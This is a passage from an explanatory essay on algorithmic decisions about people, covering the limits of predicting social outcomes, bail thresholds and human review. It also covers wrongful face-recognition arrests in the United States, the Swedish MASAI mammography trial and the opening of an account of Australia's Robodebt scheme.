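# Automating Judgement and Automating Perception: Algorithmic Decisions About People and the Case for Human Review

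## What algorithms perceive, predict and judge, and what a human reviewer does

Automated decision-making about people means using software to make or recommend decisions that an official, manager or clinician would otherwise make alone, such as whether to release a defendant before trial, whom to interview for a job, or which family a social worker should visit. The software may be a points table that a clerk could fill in by hand or a statistical model built from patterns in millions of past cases. Courts, employers, lenders, hospitals and welfare agencies use both kinds. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, cite a 2019 estimate that over 60% of people in the United States live in jurisdictions where judges consult such tools before trial.

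The standard remedy for these systems' mistakes is to have a person review the result. Whether that helps depends largely on what the software is doing. A reviewer can check a face match by comparing the two photographs, but nobody can check a forecast about next year in the same way, because the outcome hasn't happened yet.

### Perception, judgement and prediction

In his 2019 talk *How to recognize AI snake oil*, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan split applications of AI into perception, automating judgement and predicting social outcomes.

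Under perception he put song identification, face recognition, speech transcription, medical diagnosis from scans and, though he admitted they fit only loosely, deepfakes. He said progress on these tasks had been real and rapid because they have correct answers. Two photographs of faces, for example, either show the same person or do not. Researchers call the correct answer, against which they can check an algorithm's output, the ground truth. Where ground truth is plentiful, developers can reduce the error rate by adding labelled examples and computing power. A perception task therefore means recognising or classifying something when the answer can be checked at the time.

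A judgement task is one on which informed people can disagree because it requires weighing values or circumstances. The category of automating judgement covered spam filtering, copyright detection, essay grading, hate speech detection and content recommendation. People have a rough standard for these things in their heads, and the software learns to imitate it from examples. Because reasonable people disagree about the correct decision, Narayanan expected the software to improve but never to become perfect.

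His last group contained predictive policing and predictions of criminal reoffending, job performance, terrorist risk and which children are in danger. He called it "fundamentally dubious", reasoning that we can't predict the future. A prediction of a social outcome estimates whether a particular person will later do or experience something, such as missing a court date, so there is no ground truth on the day of the decision.

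Narayanan himself called the breakdown incomplete and crude, though useful, and some cases don't fit it neatly. He and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor described one in 2022 in *A sneak peek into the book*, a post on their blog, AI Snake Oil. A father photographed his toddler's infected genitals to send to a doctor. Google's software flagged the picture as child sexual abuse imagery, and Google closed his account and reported him to the police. A single automated step had covered both what the picture showed and what it was for. The software was presumably right that it showed a naked child, which is perception, but wrong about its purpose, which depends on the circumstances.

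The same post gives two reasons why Facebook could not simply train a model on the millions of decisions its human moderators had already made. The first is that software handled nuance and context badly. This is less of a problem now, because a current language model can take in a user's post together with the surrounding thread and the written policy. The second, more fundamental reason is that AI "can't make policy, only implement it". A model can learn where people have drawn the line between acceptable and unacceptable speech, but new posts keep appearing that the line does not settle. This reason has held up better because it never depended on how capable the software was.

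*AI Snake Oil* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024), the book that grew out of this work, regroups the material mainly into generative AI, which produces text, images or speech, and predictive AI, which forecasts what will happen to individuals so that somebody can act on the forecast. Content moderation has its own chapter. Narayanan and Kapoor are cautiously optimistic about generative AI but say that predictive AI often does not work at all.

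Language models make this newer boundary also hard to draw, because people use them to classify open-ended text. Suppose a welfare office gives a chatbot a jobseeker's letter. It can ask for the date on the letter (perception), whether the letter gives a good reason for a missed appointment (judgement), or whether the writer will still be in work in a year (a social prediction). The chatbot generates a fluent answer in all three cases, so a reviewer can tell only from the question whether there is anything to check the answer against. Liu and colleagues similarly apply their analysis to any predictive system that an institution uses for decisions, whether it is a simple regression or a large language model.

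### When a forecast takes the place of discretion

A system that predicts social outcomes works much like a classifier. Developers train a face recognition model on pairs of photographs marked "same" or "different", and a bail risk model on records of past defendants marked "re-arrested" or "not re-arrested". Both models return a number, and a cut-off turns that number into a label such as "match" or "high risk".

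Labels differ in the human work they replace. According to Liu and colleagues, American judges typically have to weigh the risks of flight and further crime before trial, then choose among unconditional release, release with conditions such as drug testing, money bail, and detention. They often do so quickly and with little information. In making this choice, judges exercise discretion, which is an official's or manager's authority to decide a case on its circumstances instead of by a fixed rule. If a court attaches a rule to a risk score, such as detention for everyone above a certain score, then whoever chose the outcome to predict and whoever set the cut-off have already done the weighing, even though the score looks like one more fact for the judge to consider.

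Learning the outcome later does not fully solve this problem, because institutions observe only what happened under the decision they made. A detained defendant cannot miss a court date, and a rejected applicant never does the job, so the records do not show that some of these decisions were wrong.

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) used the name "predictive optimisation" for the practice of using machine learning to predict individuals' future outcomes and making decisions about those individuals based on the predictions. For each of the eight systems they examined, they distinguished what the decision-maker cares about from the proxy, the recorded quantity that developers train the algorithm on instead.

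| System | What the decision-maker cares about | Proxy | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Pretrial risk | Re-arrest within two years, or failure to appear in court | Release, or the amount of bail |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Child maltreatment | Foster placement or several referrals within two years | Whether to investigate a family |
| HireVue | Job performance | Success after joining a firm | Whether to hire or interview |
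| Navigate | Dropping out of education | Varies by school, e.g. enrolment until the next autumn | Whether to offer a student help |
| Upstart | Creditworthiness | Repayment or future salary | Whether to lend, and at what rate |
| Facebook suicide prediction | Suicide risk | Whether someone assessed the person as at high risk | Whether to refer the person for a welfare check |
| ImpactPro | Medical risk | Healthcare costs | Whether to enrol a patient in a high-risk programme |
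| Velogica | Life insurance risk | Death or lapse of the policy | Whether to insure, and at what price |

Much of the trouble comes from the measures in the proxy column. Re-arrest depends on where the police patrol as well as on what people do. Healthcare costs tend to be low for patients with poor access to care, no matter how ill they are. Facebook's proxy is another person's opinion.

Wang and colleagues attribute seven flaws to these systems, one of which is a mismatch between proxy and purpose. Another is that a good prediction may still lead to a bad decision. For example, setting a higher bail because of predicted reoffending can make reoffending more likely. Developers also train systems on one population and use them on another. Social outcomes are hard to predict accurately, with or without machine learning. Performance differs between demographic groups in ways that adjusting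 the algorithm does not fix. Giving people a proper way to contest decisions costs money, which reduces the savings used to justify the system. Finally, people respond to the incentives a system creates. One proposed scoring rule would have allocated kidneys by expected years of life after transplant, which would have favoured patients whose kidneys failed young and so discouraged patients from looking after their kidney function.

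Wang and colleagues conclude that any such system is illegitimate by default unless its developer shows how it avoids the flaws. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the method in Normal Tech's *AI cannot predict the future. But companies keep trying (and failing)*. The team read 387 reports and articles, found 47 applications and kept the eight most consequential. They then drew seven critiques from over 100 papers and found that every critique applied to every system. This result is less striking because the team chose critiques that undercut developers' claims, and some of the matches rest on partial or circumstantial evidence, often because developers disclose so little. The team also selected the eight systems for their importance, so they are not a representative sample. The findings do support the narrower demand that developers should carry the burden of proof, and the team published a rubric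 of 27 questions for that purpose.

### How predictable are people's lives?

The limit on prediction is probably the flaw that matters most to a reviewer, and the evidence for it is stronger than a collection of cases. In 2017 sociologists at Princeton organised the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest based on a study that has followed thousands of children born in large American cities around 2000. Entrants received 12,942 pieces of information about each family, gathered between the child's birth and age nine through surveys, home visits and tests. They had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades and "grit", and whether the household or caregiver had experienced material hardship, eviction, a layoff or job training. They could train their models on the outcomes of 2,121 families, and the organisers scored the entries on other families, whose outcomes they had withheld.

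The measure was R², which compares the squared error of the predictions with the squared error of guessing the average for everyone. Perfect predictions score 1, and guessing the average scores 0. Narayanan told his audience that most people intuitively expect a score between 0.5 and 0.8.

Teams submitted 160 valid entries. *The unpredictability of life outcomes* (Salganik and Edin, 2024) reports that the best scores on the six outcomes ran from 0.03 to 0.23. The best score for grades was 0.19, which means the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) was only about 10% smaller than if the team had ignored the data and guessed the average. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports that the winners did only slightly better than a simple benchmark, a regression on four variables.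 The size of the errors depended heavily on which family a team was predicting and very little on the technique it used.

Some of the same researchers then went to find out why. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families, deliberately including many children whose grades had come out far above or below the best prediction. They split prediction error into two parts:

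expected squared error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error is the spread of outcomes among people who look identical in the data. Learning error is the difference between the model's prediction and the true average outcome for those people. Better algorithms can reduce only the learning error.

The interviews illustrate the irreducible error with individual cases. A girl the researchers call Bella had a predicted grade average of 3.06 and an actual one of 1.50. After the last measurement, her father had died and her mother had become depressed. Charles did badly in the one term that counted because he was attending online school from the basement, where he played video games. Lola did better than predicted, with help from an elderly neighbour who got her ready for school each morning. No survey question had asked about this help. Collecting more information would capture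 some of this, but every added variable makes the groups of people with the same recorded values smaller and their averages harder to estimate. With 12,942 yes-or-no variables, there would be more possible combinations than people who have ever lived.

In 2019 Narayanan concluded from the contest, and from a similar result for a bail score, that AI is not substantially better at predicting social outcomes than manual scoring with a few features. He called the claim falsifiable and said contrary evidence would change his mind. People often shorten it to "AI cannot predict social outcomes", which is a stronger claim, though he came close to making it himself on his closing slide. The claim is now seven years old, a long time in this field, so the later tests matter.

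Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, used the Fragile Families data to predict 484 outcomes instead of the original contest's six, with up to 15,160 models for each. Most outcomes were not very predictable, though some were much more so than others. Even for the most predictable outcomes, the elaborate procedure typically did little better than a simple one. These results address the concern that the contest's organisers had picked six unusually hard targets. The study does not show whether newer methods or other data would do better, because it used standard techniques on the same families.

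A Dutch contest did vary the data and the methods. In *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026), 147 researchers predicted who would have a child within three years. One version of the task used a survey of 1,382 people, and the other used government registers covering about 6 million. Entries were scored by F1, which combines the share of actual births that a model predicted with the share of its predicted births that happened. A perfect model scores 1. The best survey model scored 0.76, and the best register model, an ensemble of decision trees, scored 0.59. A fine-tuned language model and a transformer trained on sequences of life events both scored 0.57 on the registers. Training on more than about 100,000 people barely improved the predictions.

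The best models scored three times as high as a regression on a handful of demographic facts such as age and partnership status, which counts against the 2019 claim as worded. But a model with a single input, people's own stated plans to have children, scored 0.64 on the survey, and most entries failed to beat it. Sivak and colleagues also simulated the role of chance in conception and pregnancy, and estimated that the highest achievable accuracy is between 0.86 and 0.96, depending on the data and on how many births follow from failed contraception. The best models scored below this ceiling, and nobody has yet found how to improve on them.

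Group differences can be large and still be of little help in predicting what happens to an individual. In *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans*, a study of a single birth cohort, sociodemographic characteristics explained less than 2% of the variation in how long individuals lived, despite wide gaps in longevity between groups.

A fair reading is that software has moderate accuracy on the outcomes researchers have tested, and often does not do much better than a simple formula, so "cannot" is too strong. Forecasts over a few months may do better than those over the six years of the Fragile Families Challenge, because there is less time for unforeseen events such as deaths. Weak prediction by software does not imply that people predict well. In his notes to the talk, Narayanan points out that simple formulas have long beaten experts in many domains, because different experts, or one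 expert on different days, give different answers to the same case.

Liu and colleagues, including Narayanan, Kapoor, Wang and Salganik, argued in 2025 that prediction systems should be judged by their effects on people, not only by their accuracy, because using such a system amounts to a change of policy. Let Y(0) be a person's outcome without some intervention and Y(1) the outcome with it. Most systems select people by their predicted risk, roughly Y(0). To do the most good with a limited budget, an institution should select them by the expected difference, Y(1) − Y(0), because the people at highest risk may not be those the intervention would help most. There can be good reasons to prioritise the neediest anyway, but Liu and colleagues want institutions to state that choice openly. Results in education have been mixed. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, a data-driven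 advising scheme raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points, while an observational study of Wisconsin's early-warning system for dropouts suggested weak or no effects.

### The price of each kind of error

To decide what to do, even a judge with a perfectly calibrated risk estimate must work out how much each possible result matters, including how bad each kind of mistake would be. In *Prediction Machines* (2018) and related papers, the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb use "judgement" to mean only this, and distinguish it from prediction, which supplies information about what is likely to happen.

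A bail decision shows how the two fit together. Let p be the probability that a defendant, if released, will miss court or commit a crime. Let c1 be the cost of needlessly detaining someone who would have behaved, and c2 the cost of releasing someone who then does not. Treat correct decisions as free. Detention goes wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × c1. Release goes wrong with probability p, at an expected cost of p × c2. Detention is the cheaper choice when p × c2 exceeds (1 − p) × c1, which rearranges to:

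detain when p > c1 / (c1 + c2)

Two judges can agree that a defendant has a 30% risk of misconduct, and agree on how to calculate the threshold for detention, yet reach opposite decisions. A judge who thinks needless detention is three times as bad as missed misconduct has a threshold of 3/4 and releases the defendant. A judge who thinks missed misconduct is three times as bad as needless detention has a threshold of 1/4 and detains the defendant. A better estimate of the risk would settle their disagreement only if it fell below 1/4 or rose above 3/4.

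This calculation is simpler than a judge's decision, because judges have options between release and jail, and detention does harm even when the forecast was right. But every system that turns scores into recommendations contains a threshold, and every threshold implies a view of how bad one kind of error is relative to the other, or a limit on places or money, even if nobody wrote it down. For the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial score widely used in the United States, jurisdictions have circulated a matrix that converts scores into recommended conditions of release. Liu and colleagues remark that it is unclear how the thresholds were chosen.

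The economists' sense of "judgement" also leaves things out. To decide whether a post is hate speech, someone has to define what counts as hate speech, and a table of costs does not settle that.

### Rules, discretion and the reviewer

Administrators used rules to limit discretion long before machine learning. A rule fixes in advance which facts count and what follows from them. For example, a driver who reaches a set number of penalty points loses their licence. Rules treat like cases alike, and a person can see which fact to dispute, but rules can't account for circumstances their authors didn't foresee. A trained model also treats identical inputs identically, but nobody wrote its terms, and often nobody can state them. Narayanan preferred hand-made points systems for this reason, judging them about as accurate as trained models and far easier to understand.

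Discretion lets a person take circumstances into account. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine three defendants with the same age, record and family history, and therefore the same score. One is deeply remorseful, the police arrested another by mistake, and the third is eager to finish the crime. Private information, meaning facts that the human decision-maker can see but the algorithm's data leave out, is the best argument for letting a person depart from the score. It is not a conclusive argument, since a judge can also misread remorse.

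Human review means that a person with authority to change an algorithm's output examines it, either before it takes effect or on appeal. Much depends on where that person stands:

- **Before the decision.** The output is a lead or a draft, and somebody checks it before anything happens to anyone, as when an examiner compares a suggested face match with the original image. This works best for perception tasks, where there is something to check against.
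- **With power to override.** The human makes the decision and the algorithm recommends. An override is a decision that departs from the recommendation. When New Jersey all but eliminated cash bail in 2017, it required judges to consider an algorithmic risk assessment and left the final decision with them.
- **On appeal.** The output takes effect first, and a person looks at it only if someone complains. This is cheap for the institution, because most people never appeal. The person affected has to notice the error, understand it and live with it while the appeal runs.

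Narayanan now puts more weight on the last of these. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), he identifies the lack of explanation, appeal and other procedural protections as a root cause of harm that statistical tests for bias do not address.

A judge can override a recommendation for two reasons, which correspond to different parts of the threshold formula. She may think the 30% is wrong for this defendant, perhaps because she has private information, or she may accept the 30% but reject the cost ratio built into the recommendation. An agency that counts overrides without recording the reasons cannot tell a corrected error from a disagreement about policy.

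All of this assumes that the reviewer really reviews the decision. Review is nominal when the reviewer lacks the time, information or authority to change the result. Even a reviewer with all three may show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and to check it less than one's own judgement. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who studied automated aids in aircraft cockpits in the 1990s, distinguished errors of omission, where people miss a problem because the machine did not alert them, from errors of commission, where they follow a machine's wrong advice despite contrary evidence in front of them. A caseworker risks an error of omission by closing a file because the score is low, and commits an error of commission by opening an investigation on a high score that the file contradicts.

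Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and start ignoring the algorithm. In one external test, a hospital warning system for sepsis sold by Epic raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalised patients and still missed 67% of those who had sepsis. Liu and colleagues note that this rate of false alarms can wear down the staff who are supposed to respond. In an earlier trial, employment caseworkers largely ignored software recommendations about which programme would suit each jobseeker.

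## Face recognition in policing and AI reading of mammograms

Face recognition is a perception task, so it should suit human review. A detective who receives a possible match can compare the two photographs, phone the suspect, or find out where the suspect was on the day of the crime. In a series of American cases, detectives could have made these checks but had the wrong person arrested anyway. Reading mammograms is also a perception task, and in a large Swedish trial radiologists found more cancers with AI than without it.

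### How a face search works

A search starts with a probe image, a picture of someone the police want to identify, often a frame from a security camera. The software locates the face and converts it into a template, a long list of numbers. Developers train the software to produce more similar templates for two pictures of the same person than for pictures of different people. The software then compares the probe's template with the stored template of every photograph in a gallery, such as a state's driving licences and mugshots, ranks the photographs by similarity score, and shows the operator the top of the ranking.

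The operator may also set a threshold, and the software leaves out any face that scores below it. A higher threshold excludes more of the wrong people but also more of the right ones. Some police searches use no threshold and return the closest faces, so they produce candidates even when the culprit isn't in the gallery.

A similarity score measures how close two templates are, not the chance that they show the same person, even though it looks like a probability. Lawyers at the American Civil Liberties Union explain this in their *First Amended Complaint* (2026) for Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman whom police in Florida arrested after a "93% match". A former guard at a casino in Reno, Nevada, described up to a dozen false alerts a day with scores of 100%, according to Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*.

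The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition algorithms that developers send it, and the best are very accurate on good photographs. In 2018 it reported that 0.2% of searches in a gallery of 26.6 million photographs had failed, down from 4% in 2014. In 2025 the Japanese company NEC announced an error rate of 0.07% in NIST's search of 12 million people. For its ranking, NIST limits false alarms by setting each algorithm's threshold so that only 3 in 1,000 searches for someone who isn't in the gallery return a match.

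These figures come mainly from mugshots, for which people face the camera in even light. A surveillance still may show a shadowed face from above, at low resolution. In *How Accurate are Facial Recognition Systems – and Why Does It Matter?* (2020), William Crumpler of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reviewed NIST's results and reported that one leading algorithm missed 0.1% of people in high-quality mugshots and 9.3% in pictures taken "in the wild". Algorithms have improved since, but police should still expect far higher error rates on stills than NIST's headline figures.

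The size of the gallery matters too. Suppose the software wrongly matches two different people once in every million comparisons, and the police search ten million photographs of people other than the culprit:

expected false matches = 10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10

If the culprit is also in the gallery and the search finds him, the police have eleven candidates, and one picked at random has a 9% chance of being the right man. If he isn't in the gallery, all ten candidates are innocent. Florida's gallery held over 38.5 million images in 2022, according to Dillon's complaint. At the same rate, each search of it would produce about 38 false matches. A false match rate of one in a million is loose for a gallery this large. NIST's ranking threshold works out at roughly one in four billion comparisons. But at such a strict threshold, a blurred still may not match even the right person's photograph.

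More evidence helps only if it rules out most of the lookalikes. If one in a thousand people in the gallery was in the city on the day of the crime, checking the whereabouts of the ten lookalikes would leave an average of 0.01 of them. Showing their photographs to a witness is a much weaker test, because the software selected them for resembling the culprit. If the witness would pick each of them half the time, an average of five would remain.

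People can also get a match wrong when they compare the two pictures carefully. Dillon's lawyers cite simulated tasks on which professional facial examiners made errors about 30% of the time.

### The arrest of Angela Lipps

In spring 2025 a woman used stolen identities and fake identity cards to take money from banks around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo, who were investigating a similar fraud, searched the photograph on a fake card with Clearview AI, a commercial product that compares faces with billions of pictures scraped from the internet. The search pointed to Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee. According to Sottile, in *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman*, West Fargo police passed the result to Fargo's detectives, who wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also searched the surveillance photos.

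Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, later pointed out that the photograph on a fake card need not show the person carrying it. The police accounts don't make clear whether the picture on the card was of Lipps or a lookalike. If it was of Lipps, the software matched the photograph correctly, but the detectives were wrong to conclude from it that she had carried the card.

A North Dakota judge signed a warrant on 1 July 2025, and officers in Tennessee arrested Lipps on 14 July. She spent more than three months in jail there before her transfer to North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited. Part of her detention in Tennessee involved probation violations from unrelated conduct, according to Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million*. In Fargo, her lawyer found bank records placing her in Tennessee at the time of the frauds. On 23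 December the detective, the prosecutors and the judge agreed to dismiss the charges, leaving prosecutors free to refile them. Lipps left jail the next day, after just over five months in custody.

In September 2026 she sued the city and its detective, Lucas Heck, for $10 million. She alleges that she looks nothing like the culprit and that her financial transactions would have cleared her if investigators had checked them, according to FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother sues Fargo after being held in jail for 6 months*. No court has ruled on these claims. Fargo denies that Heck presented the match as a positive identification or failed to investigate further. It says its investigators used other methods, though Sottile could not establish what other evidence they had. Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match* reports that the city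 acknowledges its police had no written policy on face recognition and no in-house training in it. By December, Fargo had asked the court to dismiss the suit for good, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026).

West Fargo's detectives had the same match but sought no charges. Their department said they lacked the evidence to charge anyone over the incident in their city, according to MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026). Lipps's suit alleges that a West Fargo investigator considered her as a suspect and declined to pursue a warrant.

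The comparison is imperfect, because the two forces were investigating different incidents and may have held different evidence. But West Fargo's officers, unlike Fargo's, knew which picture they had searched. West Fargo also allowed only two trained officers to use the software. KVRR's *Fargo Police admit errors in Angela Lipps investigation, implement new AI policy* reports that West Fargo's chief, Pete Nielsen, described a match as "just a tool" and said it was up to the agency receiving one to decide whether to bring charges.

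The State's Attorney's Office had also reviewed Fargo's case before the arrest. Zibolski mentioned this when he admitted that his detectives had overlooked steps, according to KFGO's *Fargo Police Chief Dave Zibolski gives update on Angela Lipps investigation* (2026). That review presumably added little because the prosecutors worked from the detective's file.

The day after that news conference, the Fargo Police Department issued a policy, *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (2026). Under it, a match is only a lead and can never be the sole basis for probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest. Detectives should submit all the images from an incident and must record how many leads the search produced. Before a case goes to a prosecutor, they must review it with a supervisor, who checks that independent evidence supports the match.

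### Robert Dillon and the photo lineup

Dillon's case shows how a match can gain what looks like independent support. In November 2023 a man tried to lure a girl under twelve out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. According to the complaint, an officer used his phone to photograph the security footage on a computer screen. Dillon's lawyers believe the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office used these photographs for its search. A sergeant there reported the 93% match with Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers.

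The investigating officer, Scott O'Connell, had several reasons to doubt the match. The restaurant's manager had called the suspect a regular customer. On the phone, Dillon said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and described a scar running from his hairline to his nose. Licence plate readers had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles in the county over three days. The plate search is weak evidence, since readers miss cars and people can travel by other means, but someone who lives five hours away is unlikely to be a regular at the restaurant. Dillon's lawyers allege that O'Connell left all of this out of his warrant application. The sheriff's office declined to comment because of the lawsuit, according to WUWF's *How an AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful arrest* (2026).

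The application did include the manager's identification of Dillon. She had picked him out of six photographs and written that she was 100% sure. His lawyers argue, convincingly, that this only repeated the software's error. Dillon was the suspect because the software had selected him for his resemblance to the culprit, and police fill the rest of a lineup with people who resemble the suspect. An innocent man chosen this way will usually look more like the person the witness remembers than anyone else in the lineup does. Deputies arrested Dillon in August 2024. Prosecutors dropped the charges more than two months later, after his lawyer provided evidence that he had been at work, according to Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026).

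When a face search leads to an arrest, a lineup can still protect the police in court. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, then eight months pregnant, for carjacking after a face search and a lineup in which the victim picked her. White reports in *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police* that a federal judge called the arrest troubling but dismissed her suit in August 2025 because her lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause. Detroit police no longer make arrests based on lineups that come from face searches.

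### The Kentucky ruling

In August 2024 a man calling himself Ernesto Ramirez tried to cash a suspect cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. A detective, Ryan Kilmer, ran a still from the bank's cameras through face recognition software, which linked it to a mugshot of Alain Vizcay Osorio and to a Facebook profile under another name. In a sworn criminal complaint, Kilmer said only that he had found the mugshot using "investigative tools". Police arrested Osorio in Florida in January 2025, and he spent about two weeks in custody, according to Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had been working in Nebraska.

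On 6 November 2026, federal judge S. Chad Meredith allowed Osorio's suit for false arrest and malicious prosecution to go ahead. He held that the Constitution forbids arresting someone based solely on an "uncorroborated conclusion by AI", as ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports.

Kilmer had claimed qualified immunity, which shields officials from personal liability unless they broke clearly established law. He argued that no earlier case had ruled out relying on face recognition alone. Meredith found the principle against doing so in earlier cases about unreliable evidence, and thought it obvious anyway. He imagined a detective who consults a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers, about each passer-by and then tells a court that he used investigative tools. Meredith allowed that face recognition is probably more reliable than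 the toy, but he objected to trusting either without question.

The ruling has limits. At this stage Meredith had to assume that Osorio's allegations were true. Kilmer denies wrongdoing and could still win immunity once the court has the evidence. Other courts do not have to follow a trial judge's ruling. The ruling does not settle what counts as corroboration, which matters for Dillon because the police also had a witness.

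### How many wrongful arrests?

The ACLU's July 2026 complaint gives the number of known wrongful arrests involving face recognition in the United States as 15, and names 15 people, including Dillon. In more than half of these cases, a witness picked the lookalike from a photo lineup. One of the people named, Willie Lynch, could not get the records he needed to challenge his match, so his claim that it was wrong remains unconfirmed.

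The list leaves out Osorio and Jason Killinger, who would bring it to 17. Reno police arrested Killinger in 2023 after a casino's software matched him to a man it had banned. He was carrying a driving licence with his photograph and a different name from the banned man's. The officer suspected a conspiracy involving the state's motor vehicle department, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. This is a clear example of automation bias. A Reno detective later watched footage of the banned man and saw that he was not Killinger.

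Most of the people on such lists are Black. In 2019, NIST reported that many algorithms wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces in one-to-one comparisons, although the gap varied widely between algorithms.

The true total is probably higher than 17. Kimberlee Williams's arrest in June 2021 became public only in April 2026, and a defendant whose court papers mention "investigative tools" may never learn about the search. The number of searches is also unknown. Clearview's chief executive told the BBC in 2023 that American police had run nearly a million, but this was the company's own figure and covered only its product. Most searches presumably lead to no arrest, so comparing 17 errors with millions of searches would be less useful than knowing what share of arrests made after a match were mistaken. No national count of arrests made after a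 match exists.

### Mammograms and later diagnoses

Breast screening can supply the figures that policing lacks. A screening programme records how many women it has examined, and many of the cancers it missed are diagnosed before the next round. Doctors call these interval cancers, and researchers can use them to compare radiologists working alone with radiologists using software.

The MASAI trial tested AI-supported mammogram reading in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Kristina Lång of Lund University and colleagues randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the software also marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk images. The radiologists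 still decided whether to recall a woman for more tests. The team published the last of the trial's results in *The Lancet* in January 2026.

| Result | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
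| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists using AI found more cancers with 44% fewer readings, without raising the share of healthy women who had false alarms. The trial met its aim of showing that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse on interval cancers, but the 12% reduction in these cancers could be due to chance. Some of the extra cancers found might never have harmed anyone, and the trial did not measure deaths. It tested one software system in one country.

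AI predictions do not always help doctors. Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked radiologists to assess chest X-rays with and without AI predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. They measured accuracy against the judgement of a panel of specialists. The clinical history improved the radiologists' accuracy. The AI predictions did not improve it on average, even though the AI alone was more accurate than most of the radiologists. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident and reduced it when the AI was uncertain.

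The researchers compared the radiologists with an ideal reader, who would update her own estimate like this:

new odds of disease = own odds × (chance of this AI prediction if diseased ÷ chance of it if healthy)

She would work out both chances for patients who look to her the way this one does, because she and the AI are looking at the same X-ray. If both react to the same shadow, the AI has added little. The real radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own view, but also treated its prediction as if it were independent of what they had seen. The second mistake is similar to the one in Dillon's case, where the police counted a single resemblance twice. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these errors, it is usually better to give a case to either the AI or a radiologist than to have the radiologist use the AI's prediction. A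 similar division of labour may have contributed to MASAI's success, since the software decided which mammograms needed a second reader.

### From a likeness to cause for arrest

In breast screening, doctors follow up a suspicious image with further imaging and, if necessary, a biopsy before treating the patient for cancer. West Fargo handled the Lipps match in roughly the same way, as a reason to look further. Before a possible match can justify an arrest, somebody has to decide that the person in the picture committed the crime, that the other evidence rules out lookalikes, and that the remaining risk of jailing an innocent person is acceptable. The last decision is a judgement about which harms to accept, like a judge's threshold for bail.

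According to Dillon's complaint, the sergeant emailed the 93% match in December 2023, and O'Connell repeated the figure in his warrant application the following July, adding that the manager had picked out the same man. O'Connell's department's policy required officers to make their own identification and treat a match as a lead, but it did not specify what evidence they needed before applying for a warrant.

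Even Meredith's ruling does not clearly separate the face match from the accusation, because it describes the AI as concluding that a man had committed a crime. The software had only found that a mugshot resembled a face on a bank's camera. Kilmer made the accusation, based on that resemblance, when he signed the criminal complaint.

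## Automated benefit debts and fraud flags

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's welfare agency ran a scheme, now known as Robodebt, that could bill a person for thousands of dollars without any official deciding that they owed the money, whereas in the American arrest cases an officer had at least decided to accuse somebody. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the scheme raised A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts against about 526,000 people, according to the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*.

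Robodebt's central step was simple arithmetic, dividing a person's income by a number of fortnights. The system used no machine learning. It replaced a caseworker's judgement of whether the evidence showed an overpayment.

### The checks that caseworkers used to make

A royal commission led by Catherine Holmes reported on the Robodebt scheme in July 2023. Its overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), describes the older process. For years the Department of Human Services had compared the income people declared while on benefits with the income their employers reported to the tax office. A mismatch could have an innocent explanation, so the department treated it as a reason to look at the file. Each year it selected the roughly 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer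 read each file and asked the recipient to explain the discrepancy. If they couldn't, the officer required the employer to supply detailed pay information before the department decided whether to raise a debt.

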